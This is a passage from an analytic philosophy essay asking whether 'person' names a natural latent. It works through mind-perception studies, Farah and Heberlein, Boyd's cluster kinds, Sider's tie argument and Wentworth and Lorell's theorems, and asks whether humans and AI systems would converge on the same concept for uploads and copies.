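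The scales may not be natural latents over the opinions either. Gray and colleagues used a method that finds weighted averages of the ratings that account for as much of the variation as possible, and their two scales accounted for 97 per cent of it. But mediation requires the variation left over in, say, hunger ratings to be independent of the variation left over in fear ratings. The method doesn't guarantee this, however small the remainder. The factor analysis that Weisman and colleagues used is designed to leave the remaining variation uncorrelated across ratings, but uncorrelated variables can still depend on one another in more complicated ways.

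Redundancy is harder to satisfy, because a single rating would have to reveal the whole scale. In the first study by Weisman and colleagues, ratings of hunger had a correlation of 0.92 with the body scale, so they account for about 85 per cent of its variation (the square of the correlation). Ratings of memory had a correlation of 0.71 with the mind scale and account for only half of its variation, so knowing how a participant rated a beetle's memory would reveal rather little about where they placed it on that scale. Combining many ratings into two large batches would help, as it did with rolls of a die.

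Researchers can also rotate the two or three scales they find, for example by replacing Experience and Agency with their sum and difference, and fit the ratings equally well. They usually choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret. The data therefore support a space of possible minds but no particular directions in it. If anything here is a natural latent, it is all the scales together, just as it was the pair (B, M) rather than either feature alone.

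### An illusion or a cluster

Farah and Heberlein think that the search for a category behind "person" is a mistake. They reviewed attempts to define "person" in terms of psychology and the brain, and concluded that none was both specific and non-arbitrary. Joseph Fletcher, for example, proposed in 1979 that people with an IQ below 20 were definitely not persons, which is precise but arbitrary. Brain development before birth is gradual, and some of its supposed milestones depend on how sensitive our instruments are. At the end of life, if a person lost the relevant neurons one at a time, no single loss would mark the end of the person.

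Farah and Heberlein offer a different explanation for the feeling that persons are a separate kind of thing. They argue that several brain regions, which respond to faces, bodies, purposeful movement and other people's thoughts, form a network that is largely innate and works whether or not we believe a person is present. Newborns less than half an hour old follow face-like patterns with their eyes more than other patterns. The network also responds to animations in which triangles and circles seem to chase one another, although viewers know they are only shapes. Because the network is separate from the systems that represent other objects, it gives us the impression of a sharp division where the traits themselves vary by degrees.

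On this view, "person" resembles "phlogiston", a substance that early chemists thought burning things released. The word was systematically connected with real events, such as flames, but did not pick out anything fundamental. "Plant" is different, according to Farah and Heberlein, because biologists discovered that photosynthesis underlies the everyday distinction. They infer that there is often no fact about whether a being is a person, and that in ethics we should ask about its capacities and interests instead.

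Farah and Heberlein's evidence explains why people might believe in a sharp boundary even if none exists, which agrees with what Lewis said about cats and clouds. But a category can be real without being sharp, and the network's mistakes don't show that persons are unreal. Plants would still exist if people had a plant network that made them want to water green carpets. Farah and Heberlein admit some of this. They say that the comparison with phlogiston goes too far, because "Clearly some things in the world have minds much like our own", and that ambiguous cases were rare for most of human history.

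Their standard for a real category is also too strict. If a category needs one property that all its members have and nothing else does, "plant" fails too. Photosynthesis isn't such a property, because some plants, such as ghost pipe, get their food from fungi instead, and brown seaweeds photosynthesise although most biologists don't class them as plants.

Richard Boyd, an American philosopher of science, proposed a looser standard, under which a natural kind can be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some mechanism. No member needs to have every property, and it may sometimes be indeterminate whether something belongs. His main example was biological species. Members of a species resemble one another because they inherit similar genes, breed with one another and face similar conditions, though any one of them may lack a typical trait.

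Persons seem to fit this account well. Reasoning, memory, language, planning, emotion and self-awareness usually occur together in human adults because genes build similar brains, the same brain regions contribute to several of these abilities, and children grow up among people who talk to them. The abilities also support one another, since a child with language can learn to plan by discussing plans, and one with a good memory learns more language. Farah and Heberlein say that the illusion of personhood makes us talk to babies who can't understand us, and that the babies benefit from it. If so, treating infants as persons helps to give them the traits of persons, and the network that Farah and Heberlein describe helps to keep those traits together.

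A cluster of this kind can come close to being a natural latent. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the things a child meets are persons, and that each of six traits is found in 95 per cent of persons and 5 per cent of other things. If the traits are independent given whether the thing is a person, mediation holds exactly. Redundancy is poor for single traits, since one trait leaves 0.29 bits of doubt about whether a thing is a person. But if we divide the traits into two batches of three, either batch leaves only 0.04 bits. A patient who has lost all language to brain damage would still be easy to recognise as a person from the other traits.

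The assumption of independence is the doubtful one. If language improves reasoning, then a being's command of language will help to predict how well it reasons, even once we know that it is a person. The feedback that makes Boyd's account persuasive therefore weakens mediation. A defender can reduce the problem by recording only whether each trait is present, not how much of it there is, since most of the variation among adults is in the amount. The latent would then describe the clear cases well but give little information about beings with small amounts of everything, such as infants.

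Farah and Heberlein are therefore right about the boundary, but the evidence for a real cluster around human adults is stronger than they conclude. That evidence is less helpful for beings that have some of the traits for unusual reasons. An uploaded mind would reason, remember and speak as the original did, but it would have no living brain or childhood of its own, only a copy of what the original's brain and childhood produced. On Boyd's account, whether it belongs to the cluster depends on which mechanism holds the cluster together. The upload is outside if the mechanism is living brain tissue, but inside if it is the way that tissue is organised. The two have always occurred together in humans, so it is hard to tell from human cases which one it is.

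## Whether rival candidates for "person" are tied

If human cases can't tell us whether living tissue or its organisation is what matters, there may be nothing to find out. Sider argued for a conclusion like this in 2001, about a neighbouring question. He asked what makes someone alive today the same person as someone in the past, and held that there is no fact about whether it is the continuity of the body or of mental life. His argument has five premises:

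1. Our talk of lasting persons has several candidate meanings, including one that follows the body and one that follows the mind.
2. Neither of these fits our use of the words better than the other.
3. Neither is more eligible than the other.
4. No other candidate combines fit and eligibility as well as these two do.
5. A word means whichever candidate has the best combination of fit and eligibility.

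The last premise is reference magnetism, which Sider takes over from Lewis. He argues for the other four.

### Sider's support for the premises

Whether there are several candidates depends on how things last through time. On the worm theory, a person is a long object made of momentary stages, as a film is made of frames. One series of stages follows a body and another follows a mind. Both series exist, so the only question is which we call a person. Sider instead thinks that a person is a single stage, and that "I was once four feet tall" is true because a suitably related earlier stage was four feet tall. The candidates are then different relations between stages. Someone who doesn't believe in stages may still accept several candidates. Many philosophers think that a clay statue and its lump of clay are two things in the same place, because squashing the clay would destroy only the statue.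 One could likewise say that a bodily person and a mental person are two things in the same place.

Sider supports equal fit by pointing out that we talk in both ways. When someone dies we say "Grandpa is gone", but at the funeral we also say "There's Grandpa, there in the casket". Non-philosophers pressed to choose tend to say that in a sense it is Grandpa and in a sense it isn't. People also say that Jack isn't the same person since a cult brainwashed him. Philosophers usually reply that "same" here only means "similar", and a teacher can get students to withdraw the remark by asking whether Jack was never a young boy. Sider suspects that the question merely shifts the students to the bodily way of thinking.

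His main example comes from Bernard Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*. (This is not the Williams who wrote about Lewis and eligibility.) Two people, A and B, are about to enter a machine that copies the information in each brain into the other. The experimenter announces that afterward he will give one of them $100,000 and torture the other, and he asks A and B to choose, selfishly, who should get what. Suppose A asks for the money to go to whoever has B's body, but the experimenter tortures that person and pays the other. The person in B's body will remember making A's choice and will complain that he didn't get what he asked for. It seems that A and B have swapped bodies and that A chose wisely.

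Bernard Williams then tells a story that seems quite different. Your captor says that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that by then you will have forgotten his warning and everything else, and will have someone else's memories. None of this would comfort you much. The principle behind the fear seems to be that no state of mind, short of one like unconsciousness, would stop you from feeling the pain. Torture hurts whatever you seem to remember, though some fears do depend on psychology, and a man terrified of heights has less reason to dread being on a mountain tomorrow if he will lose his terror tonight. But this second story also describes what happens to A in the machine, and now A seems to stay in his own body. Sider concludes that ordinary thought contains two concepts of a lasting person, neither of which is the official one.

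Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the self and the future*, denies that the second story favours the body. He adds a third, in which the torturer says that your mind will be intact tomorrow but that you will wake up in a strange body. You would still be afraid. So from the inside we can imagine the procedure moving us to new bodies equally as well as we can imagine it leaving us in our old ones. Ninan takes the two judgements together to support what Derek Parfit called the simple view, on which continuity of body, brain and mind does not determine whether a later person is the same as an earlier one. He doesn't claim that the simple view is true.

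If he is right, the example is weaker evidence for a tie than Sider thought. The stories told from the inside would support neither candidate, while the story told from the outside would still support the mental one, leaving it slightly ahead. Sider could instead appeal to what we say about Grandpa and Jack, and he claims equal fit only tentatively.

Sider argues more briefly that the candidates are equally eligible. He thinks neither is perfectly natural, as electric charge is, because only physics deals in perfectly natural properties and neither kind of continuity belongs to physics. One candidate could then be more natural only by having a simpler basis in physical properties. Sider thinks the two are obviously on the same level, and that denying this would be like saying that Victorian houses form a more natural kind than Tudor ones. The comparison is appealing, but it doesn't measure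 how natural either candidate is.

The obvious third candidate counts people as the same person if they are continuous in either body or mind. Sider rejects it partly because its "either… or" makes it a little less eligible. It also fits our use of "person" worse than one might expect, because we have intuitions about who is not the same person. Someone who has just read the torture story thinks that A will be the person in A's body and will not be the person in B's body. The "either… or" candidate gets the second judgement wrong. Our intuitions switch between the bodily and psychological candidates and never settle on the combination. A candidate that had nothing to do with bodies or minds would fit much worse.

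Kristie Miller's *Deciphering Person-identity Conventionalism* describes another reason people give for thinking the candidates are tied, which is that a tie would explain the long deadlock. The candidates nearly always consist of the same matter, so it hardly ever makes a difference which one we mean. When a machine destroys somebody's body and recreates his mind elsewhere, the candidates separate and we have no clear intuition about which one we mean. This is a good explanation, but an epistemicist can also explain the deadlock, because people would keep arguing about a fact that nobody could discover.

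### When the argument fails

Sider says his conclusion holds only under certain conditions. If every conscious human body has a simple immaterial soul, the persistence of souls might be the only serious candidate, and there would be a fact about who is who. The argument also fails if persons exist, persist without having stages, and never share a place with anything else. Each occupied chair would then contain exactly one person-shaped thing. We could point to it and ask whether it would survive losing all its memories, and the question might well have an answer.

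Sider thinks there is a fact about which of these theories is correct, because they differ over how many things exist, even in a world with only two electrons, and he thinks "exists" has only one candidate meaning. If there were no such fact, the argument would need no conditions. "Person" can still be indeterminate, because everyone in the dispute may agree that both candidates exist.

Future inquiry might also break the tie. Somebody could invent a case that nearly everyone judges the same way, or draw a distinction that shows one candidate combines unrelated conditions. Sider suspects that ethics is like this, because philosophers keep finding new cases that help decide the old ones. He is more pessimistic about the choice between bodily and psychological candidates, where the basic puzzles and the intuitions on each side have not changed in hundreds of years.

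In a footnote, he suggests that even if use slightly favoured one candidate, the relation between a word and its meaning might be a matter of degree, and the word would then be partly indeterminate. This matters for natural latents because two errors measured in bits will almost never be exactly equal.

### "The same person" and "a person"

Sider asks when someone at one time is the same person as someone at another, whereas an instruction to protect all persons raises the question of what counts as a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these as separate problems, and on some views we could continue to exist without being persons. If we are organisms, each of us could survive into an irreversible vegetative state, but on Locke's definition the survivor wouldn't be a person. To rule this out, one has to assume that whatever is a person must be a person for as long as it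 exists. Together with Locke's definition, that assumption implies that none of us was ever an embryo.

Sider assumes an answer to our question. His mental candidate is a series of "person-stages", and he doesn't say what makes a stage the stage of a person and not of a dog. So we can't borrow his conclusion without checking each premise again.

For our question, it is easier to defend the claim that there are several candidates. Whatever they think about stages or statues, everyone can agree that being a living human being is one property and being able to reason and know oneself is another. Even if there is only one thing in each chair, we can ask which of these properties "person" stands for. Sider makes the same point about morality, where rival theorists agree that maximising utility and obeying Kant's categorical imperative are both real properties but disagree about which is rightness.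 Souls remain an exception, since having a soul could be a far more natural property than either.

The claim that the candidates fit ordinary use equally well is harder to defend, because Sider's evidence doesn't carry over. Someone who points at the casket and says "There's Grandpa" would not count the corpse as a fifth person in a room with four mourners. Ordinary use also favours the living human being over Locke's thinker for newborns. It is more nearly balanced for coma patients. For uploads, there is little use to appeal to beyond what people say about stories.

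Sider's evidence is that a single speaker moves back and forth between two ways of talking, whereas people who disagree about embryos often hold one view all their lives. Still, "person" may have many equally good candidates, as ordinary vague words do. *Vague so untrue*, by Sider and David Braun, holds that "red" is vague because many colour properties "equally deserve" to be what it expresses. So Sider thinks such ties are common and don't depend on puzzles about machines and memories.

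### Measuring the tie in bits

Nobody appears to have rerun Sider's argument with natural latents as the measure of eligibility, so the results below are derived from the definitions. For his own question, they make the tie more exact than he claimed. Take a woman's states on Monday and on Friday as the observables, and compare two latents, which body this is and which mind this is. Singling out one of about eight billion people takes about 33 bits. If no mind has ever changed bodies, knowing which body this is tells you which mind it is, and the reverse. The two latents then carry the same 33 bits, and their errors are equal for every choice of observables. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, they are the same latent. People with severe amnesia complicate this slightly. Machines like Bernard Williams's would make the latents differ, but no such machines exist, so they don't affect the probabilities.

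In real life, the candidates for "person" sometimes apply to different things, so their errors can differ. Suppose that one in ten of the things somebody meets has both a living human body and a mind that can reason and know itself. One in a hundred has only the body, one in a hundred has only the mind, and the rest have neither. As before, the observables are two meetings, each of which reveals both features. Every candidate then has a redundancy error of zero, but the mediation errors differ. One can measure them over everything somebody meets, or only over the things to which the word applies.

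| Candidate meaning of "person" | Information carried by the yes-or-no answer (bits) | Mediation error over all things (bits) | Mediation error among members only (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has both body and mind | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Has the body | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Has the mind | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Has either | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

The body and mind candidates tie exactly, as Sider's premise of equal eligibility requires, but only because as many things have the body without the mind as the mind without the body. A third candidate also scores better than both. If we count all things, the best is the "either… or" candidate, which Sider thought less eligible. It can win because the errors depend on probabilities and not on the length of a definition. If we count members only, the best is the strict candidate that demands both. So on this measure the premise about other candidates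 fails, in opposite directions depending on how we score.

There are reasons to score a candidate for "person" on everything and reasons to score it only on its members. A yes-or-no latent has two values, and Wentworth and Lorell's mediation condition covers both, which favours scoring everything. But nobody expects non-persons to form a natural class, so it seems unfair to mark "person" down because chairs and dogs have little in common. Scoring only members, however, favours narrow definitions just because they are narrow.

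### Four ways to break the tie

The simplest rule is to choose the candidate with the smaller error. In the table the body and the mind tie on this measure, but the table includes uploads, which have only a mind and don't exist today. If we remove them and keep the other figures, the body has an error of 0.05 bits over all things and the mind 0.08. Among members only, the body has an error of 0.44 bits and the mind has none. So the rule favours the body if we score over all things and the mind if we score over members only. It also favours whichever is easier to observe, which is the body for people who meet face to face and the mind for people who only exchange letters. One could argue that face-to-face meetings should count for more because children learn the word that way, but that is a claim about how people learn words and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

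Perhaps the better candidate is the one that carries more information. According to *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, for a given amount of information in the latent, the mediation and redundancy errors are both smallest when the latent shares as much information as possible with the observables. Beyond a certain point, though, adding information to the latent lowers the mediation error only by raising the redundancy error.

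All four candidates in the table are below that point, so extra information carries no penalty for them. In each row, the information and the error over all things add up to the 0.63 bits that the meetings share. Information is therefore not an independent tie-breaker here, since it gives the same ranking as the error over all things and favours "either… or". The information a candidate carries also depends on what somebody meets, because a yes-or-no answer carries most when it divides cases in half. If 80 per cent of the things one met had both features, 5 per cent had only the body and 5 per cent only the mind, the strict candidate would carry 0.72 bits, each single feature 0.61 and "either… or" 0.47. Choosing by information would then give "person" a stricter meaning in a crowded city than on a farm, which would be strange.

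A latent might be the better candidate if it is natural over more parts of the world. Blood, skin, hair and footprints reveal a living human body, and letters, diaries and telephone calls reveal a mind. Counting the places where each can be found probably favours the body, but the size of its lead would depend on how finely we chose to divide the body into samples.

A latent should be recoverable from more than one source, since a word that people could learn in only one kind of situation wouldn't be much use. But *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* notes that being able to recover the latent from every single observable is "way more than we need" if the aim is for two agents' latents to match. Two or three observables are enough. If latents matter to meaning because they let people share concepts, a candidate that is natural over a thousand parts of the world deserves no more credit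 than one that is natural over three.

**Stability.** The last rule is to prefer the candidate whose error changes least when the probabilities change. It is the best justified of the four, because words pass from one generation to the next while the world changes. Suppose uploads become ten times as common as in the table, so one thing in ten has a mind and no living body. Over all things, the body's error rises from 0.13 to 0.50 bits and the mind's only to 0.28, which favours the mind. If life support improved and bodies without minds became ten times as common instead, the figures would be reversed and the rule would favour the body.

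Scoring each candidate only among its own members reverses this result. When uploads multiply, the body's error stays at 0.44 bits, because the living human bodies are the same as before, while the mind's rises to 1 bit. Requiring a latent to stay natural under all such changes, instead of picking one, would leave only the pair of features, which doesn't determine which of its four groups are persons.

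A designer who expected uploads to multiply might reasonably choose a definition of "person" with that in mind, but they would be stipulating the word's meaning rather than discovering it.

### Unequal but not ranked

Suppose that one of these rules were correct and gave one candidate a lead of a hundredth of a bit. That lead would decide the matter if the candidates fitted use exactly equally well, but they never do. Suppose that, with fit and eligibility on the same scale, the body leads by 0.01 on eligibility and the mind by 0.01 on fit. The winner then depends on which of the two counts for more. Nobody could measure to one part in a hundred how well a candidate fits what speakers would say about uploads. Sider's footnote seems right for such cases: the word would be partly indeterminate, even though one candidate had a slightly higher score.

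In *Vagueness: It's only natural*, Ross Cameron argues that every vague word has a sharp cutoff, because one of its candidate meanings is more natural than the rest. But he also explores the idea that the world itself leaves it indeterminate which candidate that is. On such a view, the candidates for "person" would never be tied, but there would be no fact about which one was the most natural.

That indeterminacy could come from the choices needed to rank the candidates by natural latents. One has to choose the observables, the population and a scoring rule, and no fact about the word "person" seems to settle these choices. So the rivals are not tied in the way that Sider's are, where any small advantage would break the tie. If bodies became slightly easier to recognise, the bodily candidate would score slightly better on every rule, but the mind would still win on the rules where it now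 wins comfortably. The new thought experiment or distinction that Sider allows for would therefore have to make a bigger difference here than in his case, because changing the winner on one rule would not be enough.

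## Whether people and AI systems would find the same latent

The lack of a ranking would matter less if people and AI systems arrived at the same latent anyway, because a designer who wrote "person" could at least expect the system to understand him. Wentworth and Lorell's uniqueness theorem could support that expectation, but only for agents who assign the same probabilities to the observables. The agents can disagree about other things, so the theorem could apply to a human and an AI system that agree about ordinary people and disagree about quarks. But minds that have learned from different evidence will rarely agree exactly about anything, so it matters what happens when they almost agree.

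### A small disagreement that changes the latent

Agents with nearly the same probabilities need not have nearly the same natural latents. Wentworth's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives an example. Someone sends a random string of a million bits, X1, down a channel, and another million bits, X2, come out. Alice is almost certain that the channel works and that X2 always equals X1. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and that X2 is random and unrelated to X1. Each gives the other's theory a probability of one in 2⁵⁰, the chance that a fair coin lands heads fifty times in a row.

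The Kullback–Leibler divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is roughly the evidence it would take to persuade one of them of the other's view. Yet their natural latents are completely different. Alice's is the string itself, which contains a million bits. Bob's is the empty latent, since he thinks the two ends have nothing in common. Judged by its owner's beliefs, each latent has an error of about a billionth of a bit. A longer string would widen the gap between the latents without increasing the divergence.

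Two copies of an uploaded mind could produce the same effect on a smaller scale, though nobody seems to have worked through this case. Suppose the copies live apart for a year, then answer the same twenty yes-or-no questions about matters the original never considered. Alice thinks the copies will still be alike enough to give the same answer to every question. An AI system expects their answers to be unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 1 in 1,024, so their predictions are about 10 bits apart.

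Alice's natural latent is the shared set of answers. It contains 20 bits, and its largest error is about 0.03 bits. The AI system's natural latent is empty, with an error of less than 0.01 bits. Alice might reasonably call the copies one person, because they go on sharing those answers after their lives diverge. The AI system, having found nothing that they share in this way, might count two people.

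Nobody would notice this disagreement when dealing with ordinary people. If only one pair of beings in a million were copies, and Alice and the AI system agreed about all the other pairs, their predictions about a randomly chosen pair would differ by about a hundred-thousandth of a bit.

### Possible repairs

Wentworth considers whether the measure of closeness is the problem. Alice and Bob have very different opinions about the channel, so perhaps a divergence of 50 bits shouldn't count as close. He is reluctant to give up the measure, because it fits well with the rest of information theory and he hopes to connect natural latents with thermodynamics.

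Another repair is to choose the latent more carefully. For each observable, one draws a new random value from its probability distribution given the other observable. The new values together form the latent. Wentworth calls this construction resampling, and the resulting latent's errors are always close to the best possible.

Alice is almost certain that the redrawn strings are real, while Bob is almost certain that they are noise, though he gives each a one in 2⁵⁰ chance of being real. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about the channel. But Alice and Bob now nearly agree about what any particular value of the latent would mean. If Bob learned that the two redrawn strings were identical, he would think this so unlikely by chance that he would conclude, as Alice does, that the channel worked. On average, their conclusions about the real strings differ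 by only about 100 bits.

A month later, Wentworth proved that resampling always gives some guarantee of this sort. Redrawing each observable adds at most the amount of the agents' original disagreement, so with n observables they differ about the meaning of the latent by at most n + 1 times the divergence between their predictions. For the channel, this bound is 150 bits. Wentworth considers the bound mediocre because it gets worse with every extra observable, and he expects that someone could improve it a good deal.

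A 100-bit difference is negligible for a million-bit string, but for the copies the same calculation gives a little over 20 bits, which is as much as Alice's whole latent contains. Resampling therefore helps when the agents' disagreement is small compared with what the latent describes, which may not be true of a dispute about how many persons there are.

The remaining solution is to assume that the environment has one true distribution, which both agents are trying to learn. This is a reasonable idealisation for gases and perhaps for adults. But uploads do not exist, so there is no record of their behaviour that could correct either agent's beliefs about them.

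*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls tiny mixtures the "main remaining loophole" in the argument for natural latents. It adds that the two agents make different predictions, so they could in principle settle their differences by experiment. In the case of the copies, one experiment would be enough. If all twenty answers matched, the AI system's odds on Alice's theory would go from about 1,000 to 1 against to about 1,000 to 1 in favour. But designers have to write an alignment target before anyone has made the copies.

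### Whether the example is realistic

Readers who commented on Wentworth's post disagreed about whether it revealed a fault. One thought that a little evidence ought sometimes to change our concepts completely. If a clever experiment refutes one of two competing theories of the brain's activity, neuroscientists will rethink the whole subject, even though they could learn the result from an abstract. Another reader worried about alignment, because people had hoped that minds with similar training would develop concepts that could be translated into each other's, and the example shows that one way of making this hope precise fails. The first reader answered that Alice and Bob have very different beliefs about the world, and that a language model's training data probably doesn't differ from human experience in the way that Alice's beliefs differ from Bob's.

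It is plausible that people and AI systems would find the same latent for ordinary people, because language models have read an enormous amount about them. This is less plausible for copies and uploads, because neither humans nor AI systems have observations that would keep their expectations similar.

A more helpful suggestion was that a realistic agent with two incompatible theories would keep a separate set of concepts and a probability for each theory, rather than look for one latent that suited the mixture. Alice and the AI system would then both understand what it would mean for the copies to stay alike or to drift apart, and would disagree only about which was likely. That disagreement would be factual, so evidence could resolve it. But each of them would need to have thought of the other's theory, which people can do for stories about copying machines but may not manage for beings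 that nobody has imagined.

### Latents that one cannot work out exactly

The theorem also requires the latent to be deterministic, Wentworth and Lorell's term for a latent that anyone can work out from a single observable. They call a latent stochastic if it meets only the weaker condition in their earlier definition, that the observables give the same information about it.

Suppose a pond and a nearby puddle freeze on exactly the same nights. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, because it explains why the two agree, and the pond shows nothing about it that the puddle doesn't. But the ice doesn't show whether the night was two degrees below zero or nine. Whether it was below freezing is a deterministic natural latent, because either the pond or the puddle alone shows it.

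A child or a neural network might well learn a stochastic latent, and then the guarantee of uniqueness would not hold unless a deterministic latent always existed nearby. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that one does. A reader's comment on *$500 Bounty Problem* suggests that a proof might work by discarding the more random parts of the stochastic latent, as when one reduces an exact temperature to whether it was below freezing.

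In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced their own proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, that if a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one, with an error at most nine times as large. The proof led them to rewrite their paper in terms of deterministic latents. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a flaw, and Wentworth and Lorell updated their post introducing the paper to say that the proof had failed and "the problem is still open". The paper's theorems didn't depend on the proof. The failed step concerned resampling, and Wentworth and Lorell later showed, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, that a similar step works with a different measure of error. They were not sure whether to adopt the new measure.

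Lorell published a proof of the original claim on 11 August 2026, after spending about a month getting language models to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The proof also establishes a formal version of the conjecture that another researcher had already written, so it probably proves what Lorell intended. It shows that the total error of the deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic one. Readers soon reduced this bound to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the true factor is about 2.

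The size of this factor matters for a word like "person" because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. If a stochastic latent had a total error of 0.01 bits, a factor of 96 would allow the deterministic latent an error of 0.96 bits, and the empty latent would often do as well. A factor of 2 would allow only 0.02 bits, which would be a useful guarantee. With either factor, the theorem covers a single set of probabilities, so it gives no guarantee for agents whose probabilities differ.

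### How much two observers can share

Even agents that assign the same probabilities rarely have an exact natural latent. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, published in June 2026, relates the two halves of the definition to two older questions in information theory. In 1973, Péter Gács and János Körner asked how much information two people could each extract from their own observation while being certain to agree. In 1975, Aaron Wyner asked how much information a variable must contain to explain all the dependence between two observations. An exact natural latent exists only when both amounts equal the information that the observations share.

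If two people see the same coin toss, all three amounts are one bit. Suppose that one time in a hundred the second person unknowingly sees an unrelated toss instead. They still share 0.955 bits, but they can no longer extract any information they are certain to agree on, because every combination of results is now possible.

So the practical question is how small the errors can be. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, from July 2026, imagines Alice and Bob watching a room through cameras in opposite corners. It uses the weaker kind of redundancy, so a redundancy error is the information that one feed adds about the latent when the other feed is already known. For any latent and any two feeds,

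I(Λ; X1 | X2) + I(Λ; X2 | X1) = I(Λ; X1, X2) − I(X1; X2) + I(X1; X2 | Λ)

The left side is the sum of the two redundancy errors. The right side is the information the latent carries about the feeds, minus the information the feeds share, plus the mediation error. A latent that explains everything has no mediation error, so its redundancy errors add up to the information it carries about the feeds beyond what they share.

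For normally distributed observables, one can calculate the smallest possible errors exactly. In bits, they are as follows.

| Correlation between the observables | Information they share | Redundancy error for each, if the latent explains everything | Best achievable value for the largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

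The redundancy error in the third column approaches half a bit as the observables become more alike, and vanishes only when they are identical. To see where the half bit comes from, suppose Alice and Bob each have a long run of rolls of the same die, whose bias is unknown. Adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her sample and halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her half a bit of information about the bias, however many rolls she started with.

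*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* concludes that an AI system's version of any shared concept will contain something ours lacks, and vice versa. This matters less when the two have seen much the same things. At a correlation of 0.99, the best achievable error is about 7 per cent of what the observables share, and at 0.5 it is about 40 per cent. Half a bit of extra precision about a die's bias also doesn't change the answer to most yes-or-no questions about the die, such as whether it favours six, unless the answer is a close call.

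People learn what persons are mostly by living with them, while language models learn mostly from text. For ordinary adults the two sources overlap heavily, since people write about the same adults they meet. An uploaded mind that communicated only in writing would give people who judge by faces and bodies very little evidence, and the two sources would overlap much less.

### Beings outside the evidence

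The theorem's guarantee holds on average over whatever the agents expect to meet, so it doesn't cover uploads if uploads never occur in their evidence. If Alice classified beings by the body and the AI system by the mind, they would agree about billions of ordinary people, but that would be no reason to expect them to agree about the first upload.

Engineers call a version of this problem distribution shift, which happens when a system meets cases unlike those it learned from. Usually there is a right answer, and the system gets it wrong. A program that has learned to recognise cows only in green fields may fail to recognise one on a beach, though anyone can see that it is a cow. But Alice and the AI system might both apply their rules correctly to an upload and still give different answers, and there may be no further fact about the upload that shows one of them has learned the wrong rule.

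Designers could try to prevent this by describing uploads and copies to the system in advance. That would help where people agreed on what to tell it, but people disagree about these cases, so the system has no single set of human probabilities to match. AI systems are a different kind of borderline case, because they are already common and people have strong, conflicting impressions of what goes on inside them. Two observers who predict exactly the same conversation with a chatbot can still disagree about whether it feels anything. A natural latent over the observables could not settle that disagreement, because the disagreement makes no difference to what is observed.

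### How far AI systems and people already agree

Wentworth and Lorell believe that people and neural networks largely converge on the same concepts in practice. They cite, among other evidence, work by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, who used a technique called a sparse autoencoder to separate a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. This is good evidence that networks have concepts resembling ours in clear cases, but poor evidence about borderline ones. A feature that responded to descriptions of adults and children would look to a researcher like the concept of a person, regardless of how it responded to embryos or uploads.

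They also point out that engineers can merge networks into one that works. But engineers mostly merge models adapted from the same original, and such models would have similar internal workings whether or not independent networks converge.

Their remaining evidence comes from a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues on what they called the platonic representation hypothesis. Huh and colleagues tested whether networks trained on images and networks trained on text treated the same items as similar. The agreement grew as the language models became more capable, and Huh and colleagues proposed that the networks were approaching a common representation of reality. But the agreement reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether that was a lot or a little. They also acknowledged that researchers tend to build systems that imitate human thinking, which could produce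 convergence by itself.

The most serious rival explanation is that both kinds of network learn from photographs and sentences that people chose to produce. A language model has also read the word "person" millions of times in sentences by people who already had the concept. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* assumes that the two agents' latents are connected only through the data they both try to predict. When one agent's data consists largely of the other's descriptions, they may agree because one copied the other.

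A language model can share a concept with people simply because it learned the concept from their writing. For example, a model can explain what people expect of a Leo, and would largely agree with an astrologer about it. But birth dates don't predict the traits that astrologers associate with them, so a model would not have arrived at this concept by studying people's birth dates and personalities. Whatever boundary a model draws around "person" could also be copied from human writing.

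A model that has copied our concept of a person will still apply it to adults and children as we do, which may be enough for a designer who only wants the system to understand ordinary instructions. Showing that "person" marks a natural division requires agreement that the model didn't copy from us. A better test would check whether systems that had learned from sensors and raw video, with no human descriptions, grouped beings as people do. An even better one would compare their groupings of unusual beings with ours, because nearly every theory of persons predicts agreement about ordinary adults.

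Copying is also least useful in unusual cases. A language model's training text about uploads consists of fiction, philosophy and speculation, including stories such as Bernard Williams's about the machine and the torturer. From these the model can learn to predict what people write about uploads, including that they find both the bodily and the mental answers compelling. It would have no observations of its own to help it choose between those answers.

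## Whether "person" gets its meaning from natural divisions at all

A language model has read stories about uploads, but the people who wrote them had never observed an upload either. Observations would help these writers decide whether an upload is a person only if they were asking which side of some natural division it falls on. They may instead want to know whether deleting it would be killing, or whether it could inherit a house. In that case, how natural each candidate meaning is might have no bearing on what "person" means, even if natural latents measured naturalness well.

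### Whether speakers defer to nature

Chalmers's weak reference magnetism applies only to words that speakers use with deference to nature. A buyer who can't tell gold from fool's gold defers in this way when he accepts a chemist's verdict.

Speakers don't always defer to natural divisions, even about minerals. In the nineteenth century, chemists found that the stones sold as jade were two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Jewellers kept calling both jade because their customers cared about the colour and the carving.

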